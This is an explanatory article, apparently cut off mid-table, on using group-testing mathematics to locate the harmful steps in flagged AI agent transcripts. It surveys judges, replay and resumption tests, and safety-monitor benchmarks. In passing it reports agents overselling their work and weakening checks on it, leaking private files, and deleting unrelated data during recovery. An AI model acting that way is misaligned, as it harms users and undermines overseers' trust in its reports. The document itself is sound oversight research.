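# Group testing for finding the harmful steps in a flagged agent transcript

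## Flagged transcripts and the search for the responsible steps

Group testing is a branch of mathematics about finding a few bad items in a large collection by testing items in pools instead of one at a time. It grew out of a 1943 proposal for screening the blood of army recruits and has since spread to biology, telecommunications and data science. A newer possible use is reviewing AI agents' records. An overseer can often tell that a long record contains something harmful without knowing which of its hundreds of entries caused the harm.

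An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It opens files, runs commands or sends messages, then uses the result to decide what to do next. A step is a single recorded action, tool call with its result, or message. A transcript is the ordered record of all the steps in one run, which many papers call a "trajectory".

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to prepare a quarterly report and send it to an outside accountant. The run takes 200 steps, most of them spent searching folders, copying figures and correcting drafts. At step 137, the agent emails the accountant a batch of supporting files, one of which lists every employee's salary and home address. The other 199 steps are ordinary. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, then reads the transcript and labels it harmful. This label is a flag, a yes-or-no verdict on the whole transcript that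 doesn't indicate which step caused it. Step 137 is the harmful step, the one that caused the flag. Whoever has to recall the file and warn the employees still needs to find that step.

Flags of this kind are common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce (2026) ran a language-model judge over 8,600 real coding sessions, looking for agents that oversold their work or weakened the checks on it. For each behaviour, the judge returned a yes-or-no flag on the session, with extra marks for close calls and for severity. It found severe cases of each behaviour in around 2 percent of sessions. A flag is enough to count how often a behaviour occurs. Datasets for training safety monitors have similar labels. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *StepSafe* that existing datasets mostly attach one safe-or-unsafe label to each transcript, which identifies neither the step that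 called for intervention nor the earlier evidence that would have justified it. Some flags don't come from reading the transcript. In the office example, the first sign of trouble might be a call from the puzzled accountant.

### Noticing risk and locating it

The obvious shortcut is to ask the judge which step was responsible. Transluce does something similar by instructing its judge to note where in the session each misleading claim occurred. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such answers are.

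HINTBench is a collection of 596 transcripts in which nobody attacks the agent and the user asks for nothing improper, so any danger comes from the agent's own mistakes. In one, a lookup of a hotel's address fails and the agent makes up an address. The team wrote 30 scenarios by hand, in settings such as banking and travel booking, had a model generate safe transcripts from them, and then planted errors at one to three points to make risky versions. Three annotators reviewed the candidates, and the team kept only those that all three accepted, which left 400 risky and 136 safe transcripts. Another 60, half of them risky, reconstruct patterns from audits of real office agents. The transcripts average 24.0 steps, compared with about 9 in ATBench and 5 in R-Judge, two earlier collections. The annotations mark 978 risky steps, about 2.3 per risky transcript.

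Models then had to decide whether a transcript was risky and, separately, to list the risky steps with the type of each error, first from five broad categories and then from twelve narrower ones. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false ones. These are the results on the 536 generated transcripts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest detection score, and for human evaluators:

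| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the transcript is risky | 80.34 | 91.04 |
| Locate the risky steps, ignoring error type | 59.35 | 89.63 |
| Locate them and name the right one of five categories | 45.88 | 81.62 |
| Locate them and name the right one of twelve subtypes | 36.07 | 73.20 |

The headline contrast, 80 against 46 and 36, makes locating risky steps look harder than it is, because in the two lower figures an answer that finds the right step but gives it the wrong name is also marked wrong. The relevant figure for someone looking for step 137 is 59, which measures location alone. That figure is still lenient, because Wang and colleagues accept any answer within three steps of the true one, a window of seven steps in transcripts that average 24. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about four in ten of the risky steps.

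Detection and location scores do not share a scale, so the model's drop from 80 to 59 is hard to interpret without the human scores. People scored less than two points lower on location than on detection, while the model scored 21 points lower. The human evaluators had trained alongside the annotators, however, which must have helped them. More thinking barely changed the location score, which stayed between 58.6 and 60.1 whether the model had no thinking budget or one of 32,000 tokens. Stronger models have come out since, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. But planted errors in 24-step transcripts may well be easier to find than one bad email among 200 real steps.

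The judge is fairly good at answering one question about a whole transcript, but worse at identifying the harmful steps. Group testing locates those steps by asking the judge that question many times about different selections of steps.

### Dorfman's pools

In 1943 the United States was testing every man called up for military service for syphilis, with one laboratory analysis per man. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing the blood samples in groups of, say, five and analysing the mixture. If none of the five men carries the antigen the test detects, the mixture does not contain it, and one analysis clears all five. If the mixture tests positive, the laboratory tests the five samples separately. No one has to give blood twice, because each analysis uses only a little of the sample.

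Dorfman wrote that group testing is worthwhile only if infection is rare enough and testing a group once is easier than testing its members separately. When one man in a hundred is infected, the best group size cuts the number of tests by about 80 percent.

*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026), a survey of the modern theory, states the problem in general terms. Of *n* items, *k* are defective, and these form the set *K*. Each test takes a chosen set of items, the pool *S*, and returns a positive or negative outcome. The standard assumption, called the any-one rule from here on, is that a test is positive exactly when *S* contains at least one item from *K*.

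A negative result clears every item in the pool at once, but a positive result shows only that at least one item is bad, so the search has to continue within the pool.

Carried over to transcripts, the terms line up as follows.

| Group testing | Dorfman's blood tests | Flagged transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One man's blood sample | One step |
| Defective item | Infected sample | Harmful step |
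| Pool | Several samples mixed together | A chosen set of steps, submitted together |
| Test | One laboratory analysis | One verdict from the judge |

The judge takes the place of the laboratory assay, and the flag counts as a first positive test on a pool containing the whole transcript. In the office example, Dorfman's procedure would split the 200 steps into 40 pools of five. Only the pool containing step 137 would test positive, and testing its five steps individually would bring the total to 45 verdicts instead of 200. Better designs need far fewer verdicts. They differ mainly in whether they are adaptive, with each pool chosen after seeing the earlier verdicts, or non-adaptive, with all pools fixed in advance. Which design is best depends heavily on prevalence, the share of steps that are harmful. Prevalence is one in 200 in the office example and nearer one in ten in HINTBench's risky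 transcripts, if those are of about average length.

### What the comparison assumes

The comparison with blood testing assumes that steps can be pooled and tested together as blood samples can, which may not be true. A judge who sees only steps 131 to 135 of the office run sees a few spreadsheet edits, without the task, the user or the history. One can add some context to the excerpt or use replay, which means running the recorded steps again in a fresh copy of the environment to see whether the outcome recurs. Either choice changes what the verdict is about.

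The any-one rule also requires correct verdicts. Dorfman set this matter aside in one sentence, with some justification, since syphilis tests stayed sensitive even when the antigen was very dilute. A judge of transcripts can give a false alarm, which is a positive verdict on a pool without harmful steps, or a miss, which is a negative verdict on a pool that contains one. Misses may become more frequent as harmless steps are added to a pool, an effect known as dilution. Repeated judgments of the same session can also disagree, and Transluce's instructions include a "tough call" mark for sessions on which they would split about evenly.

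In HINTBench, Wang and colleagues cut each risky transcript off just after its first risky action, so every shortened version still ended in one. GPT-5.5 flagged 85.5 percent of the complete risky transcripts but only 45 percent of the shortened ones, which was the best result on the shortened set among the general-purpose models. Some of this drop is reasonable, because later steps often reveal what an earlier one did and a complete transcript may contain several errors. Dilution cannot explain the drop, because misses increased when steps were removed. A judge's accuracy on complete transcripts is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the partial transcripts that a pooled search submits.

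Standard group testing theory treats items as interchangeable, like blood samples, but the steps in a transcript come in order. Gu and colleagues start from the observation that whether an action is safe depends on what came before it. For their training data, they pair each newly written unsafe transcript with a harmless one that has the same goal and opening but differs in a single permission, recipient, fact about a source, or action. If the office worker had told the agent at step 12 that the accountant also runs the payroll, sending the salary file at step 137 might have been right. A pool that included step 137 but not step 12 would then test positive because of a harmless step.

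The final assumption, that one harmful step suffices, is sometimes true because the flag is defined that way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate a computer through its screen, and plant hazards such as phishing pages in the tasks. A program checks for the hazard after every step and labels the whole transcript unsafe if the agent triggers it once, even if the agent later reverses the effects. Under Transluce's instructions, likewise, a later correction does not cancel an earlier misleading claim. For flags like these, the any-one rule is at least an accurate description of the label.

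Group testing does not fit other harms, which are spread across several steps. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) concerns harmful goals broken up into requests and actions that each look plausible, so that the intent shows only over the whole interaction. If the pieces are split between two pools, both pools might look innocent. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) describes the same difficulty in labelling the steps of malicious runs. Marking every step as harmful would be useless for deciding when to intervene, while marking the preparation as benign would understate its part in the attack. The paper therefore labels only the steps that directly carry out the attack and warns that the rest are not risk-free. This convention is sensible for a monitor, but it does not solve the problem for a search, because a judge who sees the final command without the preparation may find nothing wrong with it.

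### Harm and task failure

A flag can also mean that the agent failed at its task, and most experiments on locating steps in recorded runs use flags of this kind. But an agent can fail without doing harm, as when it gives up on a harmless request, and it can do harm while succeeding, as when it finishes its task through a spoofed website. Kang and colleagues score task success and safety separately, with one score for whether the final state meets the goal and another for whether the agent avoided every hazard along the way. HINTBench focuses on harm, leaving out ordinary functional bugs and keeping mistakes with irreversible or serious consequences, such as a wrong payment or a disclosure of private data.

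Work on failure also usually looks for one early error rather than every harmful step. *TrajAudit* (2026) searches failed coding runs for the earliest decisive error, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses a judge to find the first mistake. Finding the first error suits debugging, where later errors often follow from it, but is less suited to finding harm. If an agent leaked three files at three different steps, the overseer needs all three. Failed runs also contain many mistakes. The training data for Scout, the system in *Locating Hidden Failures*, contain 6,257 incorrect steps in 829 failed command-line runs (about 7.5 per run) and 737 in 259 failed software-repair runs (a little under three per run).

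Task failure also differs from harm in that it does not fit the any-one rule. A pool with no steps does no harm, so a search for harm can start from a negative result and look for the steps that turn it positive. If "positive" means "the task failed", however, the empty pool is already positive, and so is nearly any small selection of good steps, because the steps needed to finish the task are missing. Pooling can still work for failure if the test changes, for instance to repairing a chosen set of steps and checking whether the run then succeeds. But this test detects only repairs that are enough to rescue the run, and when a run has two independent fatal errors, repairing either one alone still leaves it a failure.

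## How a verdict on a transcript becomes a test of selected steps

A flag covers all 200 steps of the office run. To search the run by testing pools of steps, an overseer needs a verdict on only some of the steps, and there are three ways to get one. In an excerpt test, the judge reads only part of the transcript. In a replay test, a program reruns selected steps, or reruns the transcript with one step changed. In a resumption test, the agent restarts several times from a point partway through, and someone counts how often the harm follows.

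One more detail in the office example will show the differences. At step 52, the agent copied a folder of spreadsheets, including the salary file, into a folder named "attachments". At step 137, it emailed everything in that folder to the accountant, and the log of that step lists the file names.

### Reading an excerpt

An excerpt test shows a judge the text of the steps in the pool, with the other steps deleted, masked or summarised. The test is positive if the judge says the text looks harmful. The test doesn't execute any steps, so it can do no damage and works on any transcript.

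*OS-Sentinel* (2025), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, has prompts for three kinds of excerpt: five steps spread evenly from the first to the last, five consecutive steps, and a single step shown with its neighbours. With the evenly spread steps, the judge must say whether the entire transcript is risky. That question suits a quick safety check, but the answer is partly a guess about steps the judge never saw, and a pooled search needs a verdict on only the steps shown.

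How the overseer hides the other steps also affects the judge's verdict. Deleting them puts step 52 right next to step 137, as if nothing had happened in between. With a mask, the judge can at least see that something is missing. A summary preserves the most context, but if it mentions that the agent sent out salary data, every pool will look harmful, including those without step 137.

Missing context is the main weakness of this test, though the evidence on how much context a judge needs is mixed. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge caught 58 percent of rogue behaviour when it saw only the current step, 62 percent when it also saw the five preceding steps, and 60 percent when it saw all the preceding steps. Those transcripts had at most 20 steps, and the differences are too small to matter much. Context mattered far more in *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026), which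 contains 100 risky office workflows, each paired with a harmless version that ends in the same action, such as uploading a draft campaign to an outside marketing platform. The action breaks policy in the risky version because of something earlier, such as a missing approval or confidential prices in the draft. A model caught 9 percent of the violations when it saw only the final action, and 96 percent when it first worked out the state of the workflow from the earlier steps and from records such as approvals.

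The 9 percent is low by design because Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no single action reveals the violation, so it does not measure how common such cases are. A more useful result for pooling is that a rule-based guard that could read all the earlier steps, but did not work out the state from them, still let 92 percent of these violations through.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Whether an action does harm depends on what the user authorised and whether the instruction came from the user, and neither appears in the action's text. A command to delete user 7731 has the same wording whether the instruction came from an administrator or from a planted web page. An excerpt therefore needs a fixed header with the user's instructions and the permissions in force. In the office run, the header would have to include step 12 if that is where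 the worker explained the accountant's role.

Some harm is not visible in the excerpt. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants faults in correct transcripts of agents that read and write hospital records, and measures a judge by its flag rate on the faulty version minus its flag rate on the clean one. If a fault doesn't change what the judge sees, the expected difference is zero, however good the judge is. The same subtraction on excerpts would show whether a positive on steps 131 to 140 comes from step 137 or from a judge that flags any email with attachments.

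Even the full transcript may not reveal every harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (2026) compares a judge that reads the transcript with one that inspects the files and databases the agent left behind. In two of its three environments, the transcript judge found 53 percent of the confirmed harms, and the two judges together found 94 percent. A single judge with access to both sources did no better, and missed more than the judge that saw only the files and databases. A test on excerpts can hardly find harms that a judge misses after reading the whole transcript, whichever steps are pooled.

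### Replaying selected steps

A replay test runs the recorded actions in the pool, in order and without the agent, in a fresh environment. A program or a judge then checks the final state of the environment for the harm. The test is positive if the harm recurs. *VERSE* (2026) uses this kind of replay to shorten recorded failures to the few steps that reproduce them.

Replay can be exact and require almost no computation when the environment is a simple database. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses customer-service tasks that are judged only by the final state of the database. Its method replays the agent's changes to the database and looks for the earliest one after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. This search needs no language model, but it finds nothing when the failure is an omission. In that case, the method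 labels the point where the agent gave up.

In the office run, replaying step 137 alone gives a negative. Because step 52 was not in the pool, the attachments folder in the fresh copy is empty, and the accountant gets an email with no files. Replaying steps 52 and 137 together reproduces the leak. A positive replay is stronger evidence than a positive reading because the harm happened again, but a negative replay may only mean that the pool lacked something the harmful step needed.

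Mismatches like this are the usual problem with leaving steps out. For example, a later action may refer to an order number that an omitted step would have created. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects removal altogether because it puts the system into situations it would never meet in normal use. Changing a step can cause similar mismatches with everything after it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters one of a chatbot's replies and then replays the user's later messages as recorded, so the user may thank the chatbot for advice it no longer gave.

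### Replacing one step

The alternative is to keep every step before a chosen point, replace the action at that point, and let the agent continue from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this to failed runs and counts a replacement as successful if the run then succeeds. This reverses the meaning of a positive verdict, which here means that the bad outcome goes away when the step changes, so the step was necessary for it.

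*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this as the scoring rule for a benchmark. Its agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop, where they can read orders and documents, issue refunds and send emails. A program compares the final state with the correct one, to the cent. The runs fail through honest mistakes, such as following an outdated refund policy, so the benchmark covers task failure rather than harm, although a wrong refund is close to both.

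A model under test, the diagnoser, reads a complete failed transcript and learns that the run failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The program then

1. restores the environment by re-executing every recorded action before that step, and checks that each result matches the recorded one byte for byte;
2. executes the replacement and shows the agent the result;
3. lets the same agent continue alone, five times, and counts the successes;
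4. does the same five times with the agent's original action in place of the replacement.

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. The second rate serves as a placebo control, because an agent sometimes succeeds just by trying again. The program also discards explanatory text in the replacement and shortens the rest, so that the diagnoser can't use it to give the agent instructions.

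To exclude failures due to bad luck, Canale and Soulis kept a run only if the agent failed the same task in at least two of three fresh attempts. They then replayed the agent's own action at its first irreversible step and dropped any run that recovered in more than one in five replays. That left 62 failed runs, with an average of 66 steps.

The best of 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points and the weakest scored 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. The placebo control, which restarted the run at a randomly chosen step with the original action, led to success 27.7 percent of the time. Without this control, a method that repairs nothing would have appeared to work more than a quarter of the time. No model succeeded on five of the failures, which can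 happen when a run contains several independent mistakes.

In one of the failures, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Its 44-step run failed because the email to the customer was missing something.

| Diagnosers | Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, including Grok 4.7 | 43 | A better email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
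| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | A different refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Steps 34 and 43 both test positive. Canale and Soulis accept this and say that a successful intervention need not identify the root cause. For example, an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40 can recover at either step. This fits poorly with group testing, which assumes that each step is either defective or not.

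In the two rows for step 34, one replacement scores 60 points and the other 20, so a negative may reflect a poor replacement rather than a harmless step. The score for a single step also varies by chance, with a standard error of up to about 30 points when each side has five continuations. That is acceptable when averaging over 62 failures, but a search that acts on each verdict in turn would need more continuations.

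In a search for harm, the check at the end would be whether the leak happened, and the result can depend on what replaces the step being tested. If the obvious replacement, doing nothing, is used at step 137, an agent that still has to send the report will probably notice that no email went out and send the same folder a step or two later. Step 137 could then test negative, even though it would test positive if the replacement were to send only the report.

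Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live, with one chance to replace an action just before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points with the complete failed transcripts and 30.6 live on the same runs. It was the only one of four models with a significant gap, but this fits HINTBench, where GPT-5.5 missed more risks in transcripts that stopped at the first risky action.

### Judging a replacement without making it

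Replay requires a restorable environment, and many recorded runs don't have one. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of an intervention but uses a language model to estimate its effect. The method starts from a user's complaint, which in the office example would be the accountant's call. If there is no complaint, it generates a substitute from whatever information exists about the failure.

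A language model then picks out earlier steps that may bear on the complaint, using matches in wording, numbers and file names as a guide, and gives each one a role. It might label step 52 as the origin of the error and step 137 as the place where the error shows. The method links these steps in a graph, with weights for how strongly each seems to pass the error on, and the model proposes up to four hypothetical repairs. To "apply" a repair, the method deletes the step from the graph and measures how much of the connection to the complaint disappears. That reduction makes up half of the repair score. Another 35 percent comes from the model's rating of whether the repair would solve the problem, and 15 percent from how little the repair changes, minus a small penalty for combining repairs. A combination qualifies only if it cuts the connection by at least 80 percent and scores at least 0.65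 for solving the problem.

On 126 failed runs from Who&When, where annotators marked one decisive error per run, SIRCA identified the exact step 44.4 percent of the time, compared with about 32.5 percent for the best earlier method in the comparison. On 58 longer runs, it averaged 26.9 percent across five language models. Jiang and colleagues also collected 50 runs from telecommunications work that involved real complaints and sometimes had several causes. SIRCA found 36 percent of the marked steps in these runs, compared with about 27 percent for a model that read the whole run and answered. But its precision was lower, at 19.6 percent compared with 23.2 percent, so roughly four in five of the steps it identified were not marked as causes.

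This method only reads the transcript, although it is described in terms of interventions. Every weight in the graph comes from a model's opinion of the text or from overlaps in wording, so deleting a node does not show what the agent would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label from a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the failure. They would accept an estimate in place of a replay if the estimator had first been checked against executed interventions. Jiang and colleagues checked theirs against annotators' labels, which also come from reading. SIRCA is still useful for choosing which steps to test first, especially when a complaint gives more detail than a bare flag.

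### Resuming the agent and counting outcomes

A resumption test restores the state after a chosen step, gives the agent its history up to that point, and runs it many times from there. The test measures the share of runs that end in harm. A positive result means that harm has become likely by that step, according to a threshold the overseer sets. The pool always starts at the first step and runs without gaps, as in steps 1 to 52, so this test cannot examine an arbitrary selection of steps.

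Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran such tests on failed coding runs, counting successes instead of harms. They could rebuild the recorded states for 70 of 94 runs; the others printed values that changed from one execution to the next. They also tested 95 steps that language-model judges had marked as the first mistake, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not drop. So a reader's verdict and a resumption test often disagree, at least about task failure.

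Randomness affects both replay and resumption. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems from the start, and the same failure recurred in 68 percent of the reruns. They then fed the system its recorded model answers and tool results up to a chosen point, stopping if any request differed from the record, and ran only the remainder live. The failure recurred in 81 percent of these replays, so about one in five did not reproduce a failure that had occurred, even with the model's sampling temperature (which controls how much its answers vary) set to zero. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that current testing frameworks offer little support for controlling or replaying such chance events.

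Restoring a saved state may also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states whose digital fingerprints matched exactly, in an environment where tools fail at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states at 20 percent, because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so the effect on a verdict may be small, but the experiment shows that comparing copies with each other is not enough.

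Counting outcomes over many continuations accounts for randomness, but it doesn't always identify the right step. The basic operation in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) is to have the agent choose again at one step and then continue. Doing this at an early, irrelevant step also reopens every later choice, including the one that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome.

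Mahale built a four-step example of this problem. One step retrieves a yes-or-no fact, a later step acts on it correctly nine times in ten, and the other two do nothing. Redrawing the first step, which is idle, changes the expected outcome exactly as much as redrawing the retrieval. Reusing the original run's random numbers correctly reduces the idle steps' measured effects to zero. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval's measured effect is also exactly zero, because its direct influence and its influence through the later step cancel. Although this can happen only at the weighting Mahale chose, it shows that a zero effect is not enough to clear a step. In this example, Shah's rule picks the acting step, while Mahale's measure usually picks the retrieval. The two disagreed in 52 of 60 runs.

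### Actions that cannot safely be repeated

Replaying step 137 on the company's real mail system would send the salaries out a second time. Both replay and resumption need a copy of the environment in which no emails are delivered and no money moves. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. Luan and colleagues feed in recorded results, so nothing before the chosen step is executed. The tools after it are live, though, and the outside systems they touch still have to be reset or isolated.

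*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines runs in a simulated set of apps where a block of code changed something before it failed. When the agents resumed, some applied the same change twice. Others deleted pre-existing data unrelated to the task or made new, unwanted changes, such as ordering everything already in a shopping cart. In a replay, similar harm could make a pool test positive even though the original run caused no such harm.

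### Three verdicts on the same steps

Suppose the overseer of the office run has a safe copy of the environment and applies each test to two stretches of the transcript.

| Test | Steps 50 to 55 | Steps 131 to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads only these steps | Negative: copying files looks routine | Positive: the file list names the salary file |
| A program replays only these steps | Negative: nothing leaves the company | Negative: the attachments folder is empty |
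| The agent resumes before and after these steps | The leak follows in 1 of 10 runs before, 8 of 10 after | The leak follows in 8 of 10 runs before, and has already happened after |

The judge finds step 137 by reading the transcript, and that is the step someone needs to know about to recall the file. The resumed runs point to step 52, where a better agent would have left the salary file out. Replaying either stretch alone finds nothing, and since a negative result clears every step in its pool, a search by replay would clear both steps. The overseer could avoid this by replaying the whole run without the pooled steps and checking whether the leak disappears. This finds steps 52 and 137, along with any other step the email needed to go out, such as looking up the accountant's address.

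## Searching by halves, with each test chosen after the last

Reading, replay and resumption can identify different steps as harmful, and no search method can settle which step is. Once the overseer has chosen a kind of test, though, the number of tests needed is a mathematical question. The standard theory assumes that every verdict is correct, that the any-one rule holds, and that the overseer can pool any steps and see each verdict before choosing the next pool.

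In a longer example run, the same office agent takes 512 steps. The harmful ones are steps 137, 300 and 451, in each of which the agent emails private files to an outsider. The overseer knows only that a judge flagged the transcript.

### How few tests could be enough

There are 22,238,720 ways to choose 3 steps out of 512. Mathematicians write this number as C(512, 3), and each choice is a possible answer to the search. A series of *T* yes-or-no verdicts can come out in at most 2ᵀ different patterns. If two possible answers produced the same pattern, the overseer could not tell them apart. A search that is certain to find *k* harmful steps among *n* therefore needs at least as many patterns as there are answers:

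2ᵀ ≥ C(*n*, *k*), which means *T* ≥ log₂ C(*n*, *k*).

In the example the logarithm is 24.4, so the search needs at least 25 tests. Twenty-four tests can produce only 16,777,216 patterns, about 5.5 million too few.

Aldridge and colleagues call this the counting bound. It applies whether the pools are fixed in advance or chosen along the way. An adaptive overseer picks each pool based on the earlier verdicts, so two answers that produce the same verdicts also lead to the same pools.

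Accepting some risk of error lowers the bound only slightly. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that if all possible answers are equally likely, *T* tests give at most a 2ᵀ / C(*n*, *k*) chance of finding the right one. In the example, this limit is 75 percent for 24 tests and less than 5 percent for 20.

### Halving for one harmful step

In 1959 Sobel and Groll introduced the idea of repeatedly splitting a positive pool. The simplest version starts with a set of steps that contains at least one harmful step.

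1. If the set has only one step, that step is harmful, and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, test the first half of the set.
3. If the verdict is positive, keep the first half and put the second half aside.
4. If the verdict is negative, the first half is clear. Keep the second half, which must contain a harmful step.
5. Go back to line 1 with the half that was kept.

The flag supplies the starting set, which is the whole transcript. The search then goes like this:

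| Test | Pool | Verdict | Stretch that must contain a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–256 | Positive | 1–256 |
| 2 | 1–128 | Negative | 129–256 |
| 3 | 129–192 | Positive | 129–192 |
| 4 | 129–160 | Positive | 129–160 |
| 5 | 129–144 | Positive | 129–144 |
| 6 | 129–136 | Negative | 137–144 |
| 7 | 137–140 | Positive | 137–140 |
| 8 | 137–138 | Positive | 137–138 |
| 9 | 137 | Positive | 137 |

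Each test halves the stretch left to search, so nine tests reduce 512 steps to one. For *n* steps, the search takes at most log₂ *n* tests, rounded up. The original office run of 200 steps therefore needs at most 8 tests, compared with 45 for Dorfman's pools of five.

Because the search always tests the earlier half first, it ends at the earliest harmful step and clears everything before it. It could use only pools that start at step 1, like those of a resumption test. Once steps 1 to 128 are clear, for example, a test of steps 1 to 192 must give the same verdict as a test of steps 129 to 192. Pools that start at step 1 can't be used to find step 300, because every one that reaches it also contains the harmful step 137.

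Halving is close to the best possible method for an overseer who needs only one harmful step. *On Detecting Some Defective Items in Group Testing* (2023) includes a proof that, if no more than half the steps are harmful, any deterministic method needs at least log₂ *n* − 1 tests to find one. This is true even when the overseer knows *k*, the number of harmful steps, in advance. The method must be able to end at more than *n* − *k* different steps, because otherwise all the harmful ones could be among the steps it never names. For 512 steps, the minimum is 8 tests, one fewer than halving uses.

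### What the flag contributes

After test 2, the overseer knew that steps 129 to 256 contained something harmful without having tested them as a pool. The overseer could infer this only because a larger set that included those steps already had a positive verdict. At the start of the search, the flag is the only positive verdict available, and without it the overseer would have to test the whole transcript first.

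*Combinatorial Group Testing* (Ngo and Rudra, 2011) gives the number of tests needed for a collection of *n* items with at most one bad item as log₂(*n* + 1), rounded up. The 1 is added because "none" is also a possible answer. For 512 steps, the formula gives 10 tests, but the flag rules out "none", so 9 are enough.

The flag gives almost no information about where the harm is. It rules out only the case of no harmful steps and leaves every other combination possible, from a single bad email to 512 harmful steps. If the overseer already knew that exactly three steps were harmful, the flag would add no information.

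### Repeated halving and the test of the remainder

When the search reaches step 137, it has cleared the 136 steps before it but none of the 375 after it. Every pool that tested positive contained step 137, so that step alone could explain all the positive verdicts. Steps 257 to 512 have not been in any pool. The overseer can therefore stop here only if it is certain that the transcript has just one harmful step.

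The overseer runs one more test to decide whether to continue, pooling all the steps that are neither cleared nor already found to be harmful. A positive verdict acts as a new flag on a shorter transcript, so halving starts again, while a negative verdict clears the remaining steps.

| Stage | Steps involved | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1–512 | 9 | Finds step 137 |
| Test of the remainder | 138–512 | 1 | Positive |
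| Halving | 138–512 | 9 | Finds step 300 |
| Test of the remainder | 301–512 | 1 | Positive |
| Halving | 301–512 | 8 | Finds step 451 |
| Test of the remainder | 452–512 | 1 | Negative |

The total is 29 tests. The worst case is 30, when the harmful steps come so early that the searches clear almost no other steps. If they were steps 1, 2 and 3, each search would take nine tests and be followed by one test of the remaining steps. *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) gives the general guarantee as *k* times log₂ *n* (rounded up), plus *k* + 1. That is 31 in this example because it includes an initial test of the whole set, which the flag replaces.

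If the overseer knew there were exactly three harmful steps, it could stop at the third and skip the tests of the remainder, so it would need at most 27 tests. When *k* is unknown, the overseer needs the last test of the remainder to tell a transcript with three harmful steps from one with a fourth at step 500.

### Why the length of the transcript matters so little

Doubling the transcript to 1,024 steps adds one test to each search, because one more test is enough to decide which half to search. With three harmful steps, the maximum rises from 30 tests to 33. For a transcript of about a million steps (2²⁰), the maximum is 63, while testing each step separately would take about a million tests.

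The search has to find a harmful step's position, and the number of digits in a position grows much more slowly than the transcript. With 0 for each positive verdict and 1 for each negative one, the nine verdicts of the first search form 010001000, which is binary for 136, the number of steps before step 137. The harmless steps don't need to be tested one by one, because a single negative verdict clears a pool of any size.

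The number of harmful steps matters much more. Each additional one requires up to ten more tests in the 512-step run, nine to find it and one to check the remaining steps. These counts exclude any extra work needed to test 256 steps at once instead of one.

### Hwang's smaller first pools

If three harmful steps are randomly distributed among 512, the first half contains at least one of them 88 percent of the time. A test of that half will therefore probably be positive, which clears no steps. Baldassini and colleagues identify this as the weakness of repeated halving, since the early tests in each round are very uninformative.

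A yes-or-no verdict gives the most information, one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. With three harmful steps among 512, a pool of about 106 steps meets this condition. Hwang's generalised binary splitting, published in 1972, starts with a pool close to this size. *Sample pooling methods for efficient pathogen screening* explains that the method makes the first pool small enough to capture a single positive on average.

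The exact rule, given in *Group Testing-Based Robust Algorithm for Diagnosis of COVID-19*, requires the overseer to know *k*, the number of harmful steps still to be found, or at least an upper limit on it. The number of steps still in question is *n*.

1. If *n* is at most 2*k* − 2, test the steps one by one.
2. Otherwise, divide *n* − *k* + 1 by *k*, round down to a power of two, and test a pool of that size.
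3. If the verdict is negative, clear the pool and reduce *n*.
4. If it is positive, find one harmful step in the pool by halving. Remove it and any steps cleared on the way, and reduce *k* by one.
5. Repeat until *k* reaches zero.

Rounding the pool size to a power of two makes every later split even. In the example, 510 divided by 3 is 170, which rounds to 128, so the first pool has 128 steps. It tests positive 58 percent of the time.

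| Steps in question | Harmful steps left | Pool | Verdict | Halving tests | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–512 | 3 | 1–128 | Negative | 0 | 1 |
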